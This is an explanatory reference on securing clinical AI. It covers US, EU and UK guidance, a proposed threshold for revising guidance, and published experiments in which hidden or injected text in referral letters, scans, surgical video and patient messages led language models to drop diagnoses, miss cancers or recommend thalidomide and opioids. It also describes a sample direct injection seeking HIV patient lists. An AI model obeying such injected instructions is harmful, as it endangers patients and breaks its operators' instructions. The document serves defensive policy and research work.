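# New attacks on and failures of clinical AI, and when they should change security guidance

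## What is a clinical AI system, and who writes its security guidance?

A clinical AI system is software that uses a learned model to support or carry out patient care, together with its data feeds, tools and users. Hospitals run systems that read scans, write up consultations, or answer questions from clinicians or patients, and the newest can search a patient's record and prepare orders. All of them take in content that the hospital did not produce, and anyone who can change that content can influence the model's output.

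Sector security guidance consists of documents on how healthcare organisations or device makers should secure these systems. A few of the documents are backed by law, but most are not. A new attack reveals a coverage gap in the guidance only if it would have succeeded at a hospital that had followed the recommendations, because the victim may have ignored them. Judging this requires knowing how outside content reaches a clinical AI system and what the documents cover.

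### One patient, five systems

In an invented example, a family doctor sees a shadow on a 62-year-old woman's chest X-ray and refers her to a hospital. The products she meets there are ordinary. The *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), from the US Health Sector Coordinating Council (HSCC), an industry advisory body, includes diagnostic tools for radiology, ambient listening, chatbots and AI inside the electronic health record in its scope. Her route through these products is an illustration, and real installations differ in what they let in.

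An independent imaging centre makes her CT scan and sends it to the hospital on a disc or over a network. There, an image classifier, a model that sorts images into categories, marks the nodule as suspicious or harmless. The scan file holds both pixels and text fields. Staff at the imaging centre, an intruder on its network, or anyone with write access to the hospital's image archive could alter either. The model's vendor trained it on other hospitals' scans and sends updates, so the vendor's employees, its suppliers and the people who labelled the training images all influenced how it classifies her scan.

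During the consultation, an AI scribe listens to the conversation and drafts the clinical note. It picks up the voices of the patient, her daughter and anyone else in the room. If the hospital lets it read earlier documents, it also reads the family doctor's referral, which arrived by fax and was turned into text by other software. Anyone who knows the number can send a fax, and the page doesn't reliably prove who sent it. The specialist checks the draft and signs it, which makes it part of the record. Any false statement she missed then looks like the hospital's own work to whatever reads the chart next.

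The specialist now asks a decision aid what follow-up the guidelines recommend for a nodule of this size. The aid uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It searches a collection of documents and passes the best matches to a language model, which writes an answer from them. Journal authors and publishers control part of that collection. Hospital staff with editing rights control the local protocols, and the vendor that maintains the index can change what a search returns. If the aid also consults the patient's chart, the model receives her imported history with the question.

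That evening she asks the chatbot in the patient portal whether to stop her blood thinner before the biopsy. Here the outsider is the user. She can type anything, paste a paragraph from a website or attach a letter, and so can a relative who has her password or a thief who has stolen it. No clinician checks the answer before she reads it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has suggested in a discussion paper that patient-facing functions may need stronger controls because patients are less able to recognise an error, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

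Finally, the specialist tells an AI agent to arrange the biopsy. An agent plans steps and carries them out using tools that, for example, query a record or draft an order. This one reads the CT report, the signed note, the patient's portal messages and a medication list imported from another hospital, then drafts the order and books a slot. Anyone who could add text to one of the earlier systems can now indirectly add text to what this agent reads, and the agent's output is an action. Agents vary in how independently they act. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), FDA is considering a range of functions, from producing a health risk score to prescribing medication or starting a set of clinical orders.

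The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Artificial Intelligence 2026 Guidance Previews* (2025) defines an agent as AI that decides or performs tasks "without needing human input". A wider definition that includes AI whose actions need human approval is more useful for security, because an agent that needs a doctor to sign every order still reads text from strangers and operates tools.

HSCC asks hospitals to sort purchased systems into four levels of impact before they look at vendors:

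- Low: a failure would not affect care or significant sums of money, as with email autocomplete.
- Medium: the AI supports a decision, and people review every output and keep full control.
- High: the output substantially influences important decisions, as with automated dosing recommendations.
- Critical: the AI acts on its own or nearly so, and a failure could kill, or could cripple the organisation.

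The same software can move between levels depending on how it is supervised. A classifier would fit Medium if a radiologist checks every result, while one that diagnoses without a physician's review is among HSCC's examples of Critical. The levels measure how serious a failure would be and how much supervision the system gets, but not how many outsiders can write into its input. The scribe would probably rate Medium even though anyone can send text into its input by fax, so an assessor has to work out that exposure separately.

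### The attack classes

Each way in corresponds to one or more kinds of attack.

- *Prompt injection* places instructions in a language model's input to make it depart from its assigned task. It is direct if the user types them, as the patient could in the chatbot, and indirect if they arrive in other content, such as the faxed referral.
- *Data poisoning* is tampering with the data a model learns from, so that it learns wrong or attacker-chosen behaviour.
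- A *backdoor* is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Testing without the trigger can miss it.
- *Retrieval poisoning* places false or manipulated documents in the collection that a RAG system searches. The model itself stays untouched.
- An *evasion attack* changes an input, such as a scan, so that a trained model misreads it.
- *Model extraction* copies a model, typically by sending it many queries and training an imitation on the answers.
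- *Training-data leakage* occurs when a model gives away information about the records it learned from. In *model inversion*, an attacker works back from the model's behaviour to reconstruct such data.
- A *supply-chain attack* reaches the hospital through a supplier, for instance in a tampered software update or a compromised open-source component.

Some dangerous failures involve no attacker. *Drift* is a change over time in a model's inputs or accuracy relative to the conditions in which its makers validated it. For example, a classifier may become less accurate after a hospital replaces its scanners. HSCC treats drift as a security concern alongside poisoning and adversarial attacks, which affects who should be responsible for detecting it.

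### The industry's own guides

The Cybersecurity Working Group of the Health Sector Coordinating Council (HSCC) writes the guidance that most directly addresses hospitals using AI. By mid-2026 the group had 473 private-sector members and 23 from government, according to HSCC's *Q2 2026 Report* (2026). Volunteers write the guidance. Ed Gaudet of Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals, and Samantha Jacques of the hospital group McLaren Health co-led both of the AI guides that HSCC has published, and Bill Reid of Google joined them for the later one. Contributors came from hospitals, device makers and, for the first guide, insurers. Suppliers therefore help write the advice on vetting suppliers, but they also know the products, and hospital staff took part in the writing too.

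The third-party guide, published on 15 April 2026, covers the whole life of a purchased system. In Phase 0, the hospital decides whether it needs AI at all. The later phases cover vendor evaluation, contract negotiation, implementation and training, monitoring, incident response, and retirement. The appendices include vendor questions and sample contract clauses. HSCC excludes AI that a hospital builds for itself, tools that staff use only for personal productivity, and research systems that touch neither production systems nor patient data. An agent built by the hospital's own engineers would therefore fall outside the guide, even if it did exactly what a purchased one does.

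The broader document is the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026). Its cover is dated May, but HSCC released it on 1 June with an announcement, *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026). The guide starts with who should govern AI. A hospital with fewer than 200 beds can use an existing committee, one with 200 to 500 beds should set up a subcommittee, and a larger one should have a dedicated committee that reports to the board. The guide then covers the AI lifecycle, data governance, security controls, generative AI, agents, the supply chain, incident response and manual fallback when a system goes down. Its appendices include a five-level scale of AI autonomy, a threat-model template and a technical reference on agents. HSCC covers clinical safety only where it overlaps with cybersecurity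 and tells organisations to keep a wider AI programme for the rest.

The governance guide uses "Must" for a baseline requirement, "Should" for a strong recommendation and "May" for an optional extra. This wording can mislead because the guide is voluntary, according to its disclaimer. A "Must" binds a hospital only after the hospital writes it into its own rules, as HSCC advises adopters to do.

Both guides come from an AI task group that HSCC formed in October 2024 with 115 organisations and split into five workstreams. In its November 2025 preview, HSCC expected to publish the workstreams' documents one after another in the first quarter of 2026. The governance and third-party workstreams delivered their main guides after that quarter. For education, HSCC has issued a list of ten basic terms and a fuller glossary.

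The other two workstreams are behind schedule. The cyber operations workstream is writing playbooks for detecting, responding to and recovering from AI-related incidents. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Q1 2026 Report* (2026) scheduled an operations and defence playbook for May or June, and the second-quarter report moved it to August. The secure-by-design workstream, which addresses makers of AI-enabled devices and covers poisoning, model manipulation and the exploitation of drift, had slipped to the second half of the year. A topic that seems to be missing from HSCC's guidance may therefore be in a document still being drafted, although the governance guide already has a template for incident response.

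### Where the law applies

HIPAA, the 1996 health privacy law, requires American hospitals to maintain technical and administrative safeguards, as TechTarget's *New HSCC guidance tackles third-party AI risk* notes, but the law long predates clinical AI. The federal health department also publishes cybersecurity performance goals for the sector, which prioritize multi-factor authentication, an asset inventory, prompt patching and incident planning. These goals are voluntary, according to *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026), a post by ASPR, the office that coordinates the department's work on health-sector security.

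Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is the binding text for device makers. It covers "cyber devices", roughly those that contain software and can connect to the internet. Alavoodin, a regulatory affairs specialist, lists its three core elements: a plan for managing security after sale, processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of the device's software components. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which replaced a June 2025 version on 3 February, explains what the agency would like in an application to market such a device. Its advice is formally a recommendation, and Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* likewise notes that FDA mandates no specific technical measures.

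A maker would still be unwise to ignore the document, because FDA staff decide whether the product reaches the market. Exponent (2026) also reports that the manual for FDA inspectors, in effect since 2 February, has a section on cybersecurity.

FDA's separate guidance on AI-enabled devices, which covers marketing applications and management over the product's life, has been a draft since January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency now lists it among its top priorities to finish in fiscal year 2027.

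All of this applies only if the product is a medical device, and much clinical AI is not. Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition, and FDA reinterpreted the exclusion in January 2026. Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* lists four conditions that software must meet to be excluded. It must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work from ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses, single test results and published guidelines. It must also support a clinician's judgement without issuing commands, and show enough of the basis for a recommendation that the clinician can review it independently.

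The five systems fall on different sides of that line:

- The image classifier fails the first condition, so it is a device.
- The RAG decision aid can probably stay outside if it shows its sources and leaves the choice to the doctor.
- Ambient scribes appear in HSCC's list of products as "non-FDA regulated".
- The chatbot cannot use this exclusion when it advises patients, because the exclusion covers recommendations to health professionals. Whether FDA would regulate it depends on what its maker intends it for.
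- The agent goes beyond recommending once it places orders, and FDA is still asking the public how to handle such systems.

The revised policy probably lets more AI decision support reach clinicians without FDA review, according to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products*.

The duties in section 524B therefore apply most clearly to the classifier and may not apply to the scribe or the decision aid, although both read text that outsiders wrote. For products that section 524B doesn't cover, a hospital can rely on its own HIPAA duties, the voluntary guides and its contracts. The sample clauses appended to HSCC's third-party guide matter more than most appendices, because a vendor that signs one must do what the guide only recommends.

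### General AI security references, Europe and the UK

Three other bodies supply much of the vocabulary. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes both the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, for organisations in any industry, and a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes the LLM Top 10, a ranked list of the main risks in applications built on language models. MITRE publishes ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers have used, or researchers have demonstrated, against AI systems. A hospital's security team uses ATLAS to check whether its defences address those techniques, not as a standard to comply with. HSCC drew on the NIST framework for the third-party guide and matched the OWASP list to healthcare controls in an appendix to the governance guide, so a small hospital may encounter this material only through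 HSCC.

Europe sets more of its security requirements in law. According to the software firm IntuitionLabs, the Medical Device Regulation, the AI Act and the NIS2 Directive impose duties on risk management, incident reporting and secure design comparable to the American ones. The Medical Device Regulation applies to device makers. The AI Act applies to both developers and organisations that use AI, and its obligations take effect in stages. NIS2 applies to hospitals through national laws on essential services. In the UK, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply to device makers, and NHS England requires organisations that handle NHS patient data to assess themselves against its Data Security and Protection Toolkit.

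| Document | Whom it addresses | Force |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA safeguards (US) | Hospitals, insurers and their contractors | Binding |
| Section 524B (US) | Makers of cyber devices | Binding |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance, February 2026 | Device makers | Recommendations |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices, January 2025 | Device makers | Draft |
| HSCC third-party and governance guides, 2026 | Healthcare organisations | Voluntary |
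| Federal cybersecurity performance goals (US) | Healthcare organisations | Voluntary |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation | Voluntary |
| OWASP LLM Top 10 | Developers and security teams | Voluntary |
| MITRE ATLAS | Security teams | Reference catalogue |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Device makers | Binding |
| EU AI Act | Developers and users of AI | Binding, in stages |
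| EU NIS2 Directive | Essential services, including hospitals | Binding through national law |
| UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Device makers | Binding |
| NHS Data Security and Protection Toolkit | Organisations handling NHS patient data | Required by NHS England |

### Developments since August 2026

The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices on 18 August (FDA, 2026). The agency is seeking views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards, with comments due by 19 October. The paper has no legal force, and Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stresses that it is neither draft nor final guidance. Some of its 26 questions are about agents. Crowell & Moring report that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty at approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards, which could change how much security work happens before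 a product reaches patients. Draft guidance on generative AI is on the agency's list for fiscal 2027.

Singapore's Health Sciences Authority finished a best-practice guide to medical device cybersecurity in August. The guide is for healthcare providers as well as manufacturers, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), whereas FDA wrote its February document for industry.

A second American group has started writing security guidance. The Coalition for Health AI (2026), a non-profit founded by clinicians, announced a security work group of nearly 100 members on 12 August and promised playbooks by the end of the year. Its main subject is what attackers and defenders can do with the most capable general AI models, which overlaps only partly with attacks on a hospital's own clinical AI. Gaudet, who co-led both HSCC guides, sits on its leadership council.

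HSCC's operations playbook was due in August, but when ASPR surveyed the year's HSCC publications on AI in October, it listed only the third-party and governance guides.

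## When is a new attack or failure a reason to change guidance?

After an attack on a clinical AI system, investigators should find out what the existing guidance recommended and whether the hospital followed it. These two facts determine whether the guidance needs rewriting.

### Three explanations for an incident

Some attacks succeed because sound guidance wasn't followed. This appears to be true of a recent attack on MONAI Label, an open-source server that research teams use to label scans and train imaging models. In September 2026, attackers used AI agents to find an unknown flaw in the software and took full control of a university's server, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026). The server didn't check where it saved uploaded files, and its login is off by default, so anyone who could reach it over the network could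 plant a file. No patch existed, so prompt patching would not have helped. Turning on the login and blocking untrusted networks would have prevented this attack, and both are standard advice in any industry. Rewording that advice would do little to protect other universities with open servers. Someone has to check the settings, or the maintainers have to turn the login on by default.

In other cases the guidance is sound but too vague to act on. The Health Sector Coordinating Council defines AI cyber governance partly as continuous monitoring for weaknesses such as model evasion, model inversion and data poisoning. That definition doesn't specify what to measure or how often, so the guide's chapters on controls have to supply those details. A recommendation is too vague if two competent teams could both honestly claim to have followed it but only one would have stopped the attack.

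Some generality is useful because a rule that names a particular technique can go out of date. Examples can make a general recommendation usable without adding a rule. FDA's device cybersecurity guidance is general, but according to Bloomberg Government, it includes examples of how to apply ISO 13485, a quality-management standard, to device security.

If following the guidance would not have helped against a new attack or failure, the guidance has a coverage gap. For example, a hospital might test a purchased model as thoroughly as anyone recommends and still miss a backdoor.

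Guidance needs revision only if it is vague or doesn't cover the attack or failure. If a hospital ignored sound advice, the remedy is money, training, enforcement or safer default settings, but investigators should still ask why. If a rural hospital couldn't have run the recommended control because it had no security staff, the advice was as unusable there as vague advice would have been.

### Thresholds already in use

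Even a real coverage gap may be too minor or speculative to justify new guidance. CISA, FDA and MITRE each have a way of ranking security findings, but none designed theirs for this decision.

CISA, the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for adding a flaw:

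- It has a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known software vulnerability.
- There is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it in the wild.
- Affected organisations have a clear action to take, such as installing an update.

CISA counts failed attempts as exploitation, including attacks on a honeypot (a decoy system set up to attract intruders), so a flaw can be listed without a victim. Scanning for the flaw doesn't count, and neither does a researcher's proof of concept. The clear action can be to remove the product. In November CISA listed a flaw in Idunno.AntiCsrf, an abandoned web-security library that will probably never get a patch. The security firm Mandiant advised organisations to replace it, according to Help Net Security's *Exploited* (2026).

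These criteria predate Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA (2026) issued in June. ExecutiveGov reports that it revokes the directive that had governed the catalogue. Federal agencies now prioritize patches by four factors: whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether an attacker can automate the exploit, and how much control the attacker would gain. They defer lower-risk flaws. CISA still looks for evidence of exploitation before listing a flaw. In September it added one in a Cisco product after finding evidence that attackers were using it, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Flags Actively Exploited Cisco ISE Flaw With No Workaround*.

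KEV includes AI software when it has a conventional flaw. In August CISA added a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, that let attackers run code without logging in (The Hacker News, *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited*, 2026). 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log* records November entries for MONAI Label and for LiteLLM, which connects applications to language models. Prompt injection fits the catalogue less well because a CVE number can identify a flaw in a particular product, but language models' tendency to follow instructions in their input isn't confined to one product or version.

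FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) bases its threshold on the risk of harm to patients. A risk is controlled when the remaining chance that a vulnerability will harm a patient is acceptably low, and uncontrolled when that chance is unacceptable because the safeguards are inadequate. To decide which applies, a manufacturer considers how likely an exploit is, how it would affect the device's safety and essential performance, and how severely it could hurt a patient. Safeguards outside the device also count, such as disconnecting it from the hospital's network if it works safely without it. Manufacturers generally don't have to report routine patches for controlled risks.

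FDA recommends mitigating risks "early and prior to exploitation", and it says manufacturers should assess signals including a security researcher's finding or an event in another industry. However, its definition of patient harm covers only physical injury, damage to health and death, not the loss of confidential records.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue labels techniques by maturity. Roughly, a "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in a red-team exercise or similar trial on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has been used in a real attack. MITRE revises the catalogue often, so a policy that uses these labels should cite the release. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (Rahi, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 5.5.0 contained 167 techniques. The labels apply across all industries, so an attack on an office email assistant could make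 a form of prompt injection "realized" without showing that it works on a hospital's summariser or that a doctor would miss the result.

### Five tests for revising guidance

The following five tests are this reference's own synthesis of the three schemes, and no agency has adopted them.

1. *The pattern works on current systems.* Someone has reproduced it on products that hospitals use now, in a realistic installation. This is close to ATLAS's "demonstrated" label and easier to meet than CISA's requirement for exploitation in the wild.
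2. *The attacker needs only realistic access.* Sending a fax or typing into a patient portal qualifies. Control of a vendor's training servers doesn't, unless someone shows how an attacker could plausibly get it. For a failure without an attacker, such as drift, the equivalent is that the conditions causing it arise in ordinary hospital work.
3. *Serious harm could pass the human check.* In FDA's terms, a clinician's review is a safeguard outside the product, and it may not be adequate. Large leaks of patient records also count as serious here, because hospital guidance covers privacy as well as physical safety.
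4. *Products or sites share the weakness.* CISA lists flaws in particular products, and FDA's manufacturers assess their own devices. Sector guidance applies to everyone, so a mistake by one vendor usually calls for a patch and a warning to its customers.
5. *A control exists that guidance could require.* As with KEV, the control needn't be a patch. Switching off a function or removing the product is enough if hospitals can do it without causing greater harm.

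A pattern justifies revising guidance if it passes all five tests and the existing guidance was too vague or would not have helped. A pattern that fails only because no control exists still deserves a warning, and hospitals may need to limit how they use the product. If nobody has reproduced the pattern on current systems, the next step is more testing.

These tests require judgement because "serious" and "realistic" have no numerical cut-offs. A hospital with a different fax system or more careful reviewers could reach another answer. People who disagree can at least use the tests to identify which fact they need to establish.

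### Two invented findings

Suppose testers bring two results to HSCC. In one, a patient types a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules, into the chatbot in her own patient portal. The chatbot then gives her medication advice that the hospital had instructed it not to give. The testers have reproduced this in one vendor's product.

In the other, someone faxes a referral containing text that a person would overlook but that the hospital's software reads. The AI summary then leaves out the patient's blood thinner. The testers have sent real faxes through ordinary hospital equipment and got the same result with several vendors' current summarisers. Real faxes matter because text hidden on a screen may become visible, or disappear, when a fax machine turns the page into a black-and-white image.

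| Test | Jailbreak typed by the user | Hidden text in a faxed referral |
|---|---|---|
| Works on current systems | Yes | Yes |
| Realistic access | Yes, her own login | Yes, the fax number |
| Serious harm could pass the human check | Usually no | Yes |
| Shared weakness | Not shown | Yes, several vendors |
| Control exists | Yes, the vendor can restrict the chatbot | Probably |

No clinician checks the chatbot's answer, but only the patient who deliberately bypassed the rules receives it. HSCC could reasonably pass this finding to the vendor and leave its guidance alone. It would have reason to change the guidance if the chatbot could open other patients' records, if people in a suicidal crisis could use the same method to get dangerous advice, or if the jailbreak worked on many vendors' chatbots and put users at serious risk.

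A specialist reading a fluent summary of the fax has no reason to suspect that a drug is missing unless she opens the original. Possible controls include showing the original page beside the summary and taking the medication list from the pharmacy record. The entry in the table is "probably" because the testers would still need to show that such a control works in a busy clinic.

HSCC would then have to compare the fax attack with its existing guidance. Suppose the guidance recommends filtering input to language models. If the hospital had no filter, it ignored sound advice. If it filtered typed input but not faxes, and the wording allowed either reading, the guidance was too vague. If it filtered faxes as well and the text still got through, the guidance has a coverage gap.

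### Waiting for a confirmed attack

Critics of a strict evidence threshold argue that waiting for confirmed exploitation means waiting until someone has harmed patients. The MONAI Label case gives them some support. The attackers' AI agents took about 11 minutes to start writing files to the server. The CVE record followed on 20 November, about two months after the attack, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-133968* (2026). CISA added the flaw to KEV three days later and gave federal agencies until 26 November to act, according to Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026). Most of the delay therefore came before the CVE record existed. Amazon reconstructed the attack after finding the attackers' control panel on the open internet without a password, and more careful attackers might have stayed hidden for longer.

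Attacks on a model's output may be even harder to confirm. A summary that omits a drug because of hidden text looks the same as one that omits it by mistake, so a hospital might correct the error without looking for a cause. Rahi and colleagues describe a similar problem with conventional attacks on healthcare, where attackers' early preparations leave few traces and so generate few incident reports. They warn defenders not to stop monitoring for those preparations just because records are scarce.

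The argument against acting on every laboratory result is that it would overwhelm hospitals with changes. Ordinary software flaws show how large the volume can get. IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* reports that organisations had published more than 67,000 CVEs in 2026 by mid-September, and cites a forecast of 96,000 for the year. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue had only 1,814 entries with deadlines by early December, after five years of listings, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*. CISA is also sending out less unprioritised material, and planned to end its weekly vulnerability bulletin on 28 September, according to *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* (Kovacs, 2026).

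The comparison has limits, because one revision of guidance can address thousands of individual flaws. But each revision still requires hospitals to adopt new policies, contracts and staff training, and it can also draw attention away from more common attacks. Rahi and colleagues found that researchers had built most threat models for clinical AI from laboratory demonstrations. When they analyzed 679 exploited flaws relevant to healthcare, they found that most corresponded to one conventional technique, breaking in through public-facing applications.

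The five tests therefore require a realistic demonstration but not an actual victim. This standard is lower than KEV's, which is reasonable because a KEV listing can give federal agencies only three days to act, while hospitals can adopt voluntary guidance more gradually. The other four tests exclude many laboratory results that would never matter in a hospital.

The more burdensome a control is, the stronger the demonstration should be. Showing the original referral beside its summary is fairly easy, so good results from a few products could justify recommending it. Banning faxed documents from AI summaries would be much more disruptive for hospitals that receive most of their referrals by fax. HSCC should want stronger evidence before recommending a ban, such as attempted attacks on working hospitals or proof that less burdensome controls fail.

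## Can text hidden in a record or image take over a clinical language model?

In published experiments, researchers have made language models hide diagnoses, miss cancers and recommend dangerous drugs by adding text to a letter, a scan or a patient's message. The experiments differ in how much the attacker has to control, and most tested a model without the software and staff that would surround it in a hospital. Both points matter as much as the success rates when judging the risk.

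### Why a model mixes up instructions and data

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text in numerical form. A hospital's summarisation software first joins the vendor's standing instructions (the system prompt), the doctor's request and documents from the chart into one sequence. If the model accepts images, the software turns those into numbers and adds them too. The model then calculates a likely next token from the whole sequence, appends it and repeats. No separate component decides which sentences are instructions and which are material to summarise.

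Databases once had a similar weakness. If a website pasted a visitor's text straight into a database command, the visitor could type extra commands and the database would run them. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text only as data. Language models have no such separate channel and, as Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) put it in *What the model knows but does not say*, no formal way to tell instructions from data. Developers do mark where the system prompt ends and a document begins, and they train models to give the system prompt priority. But models learn this priority from examples, so they usually follow it but not always.

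Hidden instructions are harder to filter out of clinical documents because these documents are full of legitimate instructions. A discharge letter may ask the family doctor to repeat a blood test in a week or stop a drug before surgery. A good summary has to include both, so a filter that removed every instruction would remove part of the care plan.

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives an example of a direct injection, in which a user tells a poorly secured system to drop its rules and list every patient with HIV. In an indirect injection, the person who relies on the answer may never see the instruction.

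### From a referral letter to a wrong summary

Suppose the family doctor's referral for the woman with the lung nodule mentions her blood thinner. An indirect injection could then proceed as follows:

1. Someone adds a paragraph to the letter before it reaches the hospital. This could be an employee of the practice, an intruder in its email, or a stranger who faxes a forged letter.
2. The hospital's software extracts the text and files it under her name. In an electronic letter, the paragraph could be invisible to a person and still readable by software. On a fax, an attacker would more likely disguise it as routine small print.
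3. The specialist opens the chart, and the summariser puts the letter into the model's input after its own instructions.
4. The model treats the added paragraph as a further instruction about how to write the summary, and leaves out the blood thinner.
5. The specialist plans the biopsy from the summary and signs it into the record, where other software may later read it.

Hauke and colleagues tested the part of this chain that happens inside the model. They took 50 real, de-identified discharge summaries from a research database and asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to summarise the main conditions. In some copies they inserted a paragraph, disguised as the hospital's style guide, with instructions to write a brief, optimistic summary and leave out diagnoses, abnormal results and medications. In others they forged the markers that separate a system instruction from ordinary text.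 The model's summaries still read fluently, but the clinical content was gone. In one case, the discharge summary recorded a kidney cancer, but the model's summary contained only general reassurance.

They also tried to make the model recommend nifedipine, a blood pressure drug. Gemma never did so from a clean letter, but it did for 35 of the 50 letters with the disguised paragraph and for all 50 with the forged markers.

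The omission attack was crude because it removed everything. A specialist expecting a patient with a lung nodule would probably notice a summary that mentions no illness. A single missing drug would be harder to spot, but Hauke and colleagues did not test that.

### Text inside scans and surgical video

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues gave the earlier demonstration in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025). They collected 18 images of confirmed cancers from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, microscopy and skin photography. They asked four models to describe each image, with and without an added instruction to report the organ as healthy. The instruction appeared in the written request, in the image itself, or in another image shown just before it. Across 594 attacks, all four models missed far more cancers than they did without the instruction.

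| Model | Cancers missed without the attack | Cancers missed with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude-3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Clusmann and colleagues left out Gemini 1.5 because its safeguards blocked radiology images. Besides large, clear text, they tried faint and tiny lettering that a person could easily overlook. This lettering worked about as well as the large text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint lettering worked much less well on the two Claude models, perhaps because they could not read it reliably.

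The attacker in this study only needs to alter an image before the hospital receives it, which an outside imaging centre that sends scans on a disc could do. Even without an attack, the models missed between 17% and 41% of obvious cancers, so no hospital should have relied on them for this task. The study is good evidence that the attack works on images, but it provides little evidence of how often a working radiology product would fail.

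Surgical video gives an attacker more places to put text. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested models on 100 short clips and eight tasks, such as spotting bleeding, a polyp or a needle left inside the patient. They overlaid a small box that imitated the status display of another detection system and gave a false result. With the box on screen throughout, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 70% to 16% for Qwen 2.5-VL. It fell to 22% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 24% for GPT-o4-mini-high. A box in only the first or last frame also lowered every model's accuracy, but by less.

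A surgeon might notice an odd box, so Zhang and colleagues also disguised the text as a routine equipment readout. GPT-o4-mini-high recognised bleeding in 80% of the clips that showed it, but this fell to 50% with either the obvious box or the disguised text. The other three models performed better with the disguised text than with the obvious box.

These overlays make false statements rather than give commands, so they overlap with the problem of false medical claims in documents. The attacker also needs access that is harder to get than in the oncology study. Zhang and colleagues imagine an attacker between the endoscopy equipment and the model, perhaps on a network connection to a cloud service. Someone in that position could replace the whole video, so hidden text adds less danger here than it does in a letter.

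### Messages changed on their way to the model

The most widely quoted attack success rate, 94.4%, comes from an experiment on patient chatbots that did not involve text hidden in a record. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports on 216 simulated conversations between a patient and a model, half of them controls. Both the attack and control conversations covered 12 scenarios and three inexpensive models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-flash-lite and Claude-3-haiku), with three runs of each combination.

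In the attacked conversations, a script added instructions to the patient's second message, the request for treatment, before the model received it. For moderate and high-harm scenarios, the instructions used details of the patient's case to promote red ginseng or an opioid. For the most dangerous scenarios, they cited invented meta-analyses or guidelines. Lee and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model's next main recommendation was unsafe, which happened in 102 of 108 attacked conversations and 4 of 108 controls. In 75 of the attacked conversations, the unsafe advice was still there two turns later.

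They call the attack "webhook-simulated". A webhook is an automatic message from one program to another, and here the script stood in for malicious code between the patient and the model. In practice, the attacker would need a rogue browser extension, a compromised plug-in or control of the chatbot's own software, which takes much more access than sending a fax. Code that can rewrite a patient's outgoing message can often rewrite the answer on her screen too, and then the attacker wouldn't need to fool the model.

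The study's figure of 91.7% for extremely high-harm scenarios is probably mislabelled. It represents 33 of 36 attempts, but Lee and colleagues list five such scenarios, which would make 45 attempts. They also report that Claude-3-haiku refused thalidomide three times, and the other three failed attempts involved opioids for a cough, which they class as high harm. This suggests that they swapped the results for the two categories. The correct figure would then be 42 of 45, or 93.3%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

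In October 2025, three flagship models were tested in one scenario, a pregnant woman with nausea. Hidden instructions in her first message promoted thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five. None recommended it in the control conversations. Five attempts are enough to show that the attack can work on a flagship model, but even five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate of only about half.

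### How often the harm is severe

An attack can technically succeed without endangering anyone, for example by making a model cite the wrong source. *MPIB*, a benchmark for medical prompt injection (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), therefore graded answers from 0 to 4 by the harm they could cause and counted grades 3 and 4 as severe. It tested 13 open models, comparing attacks in the user's question with attacks in a document the model had looked up.

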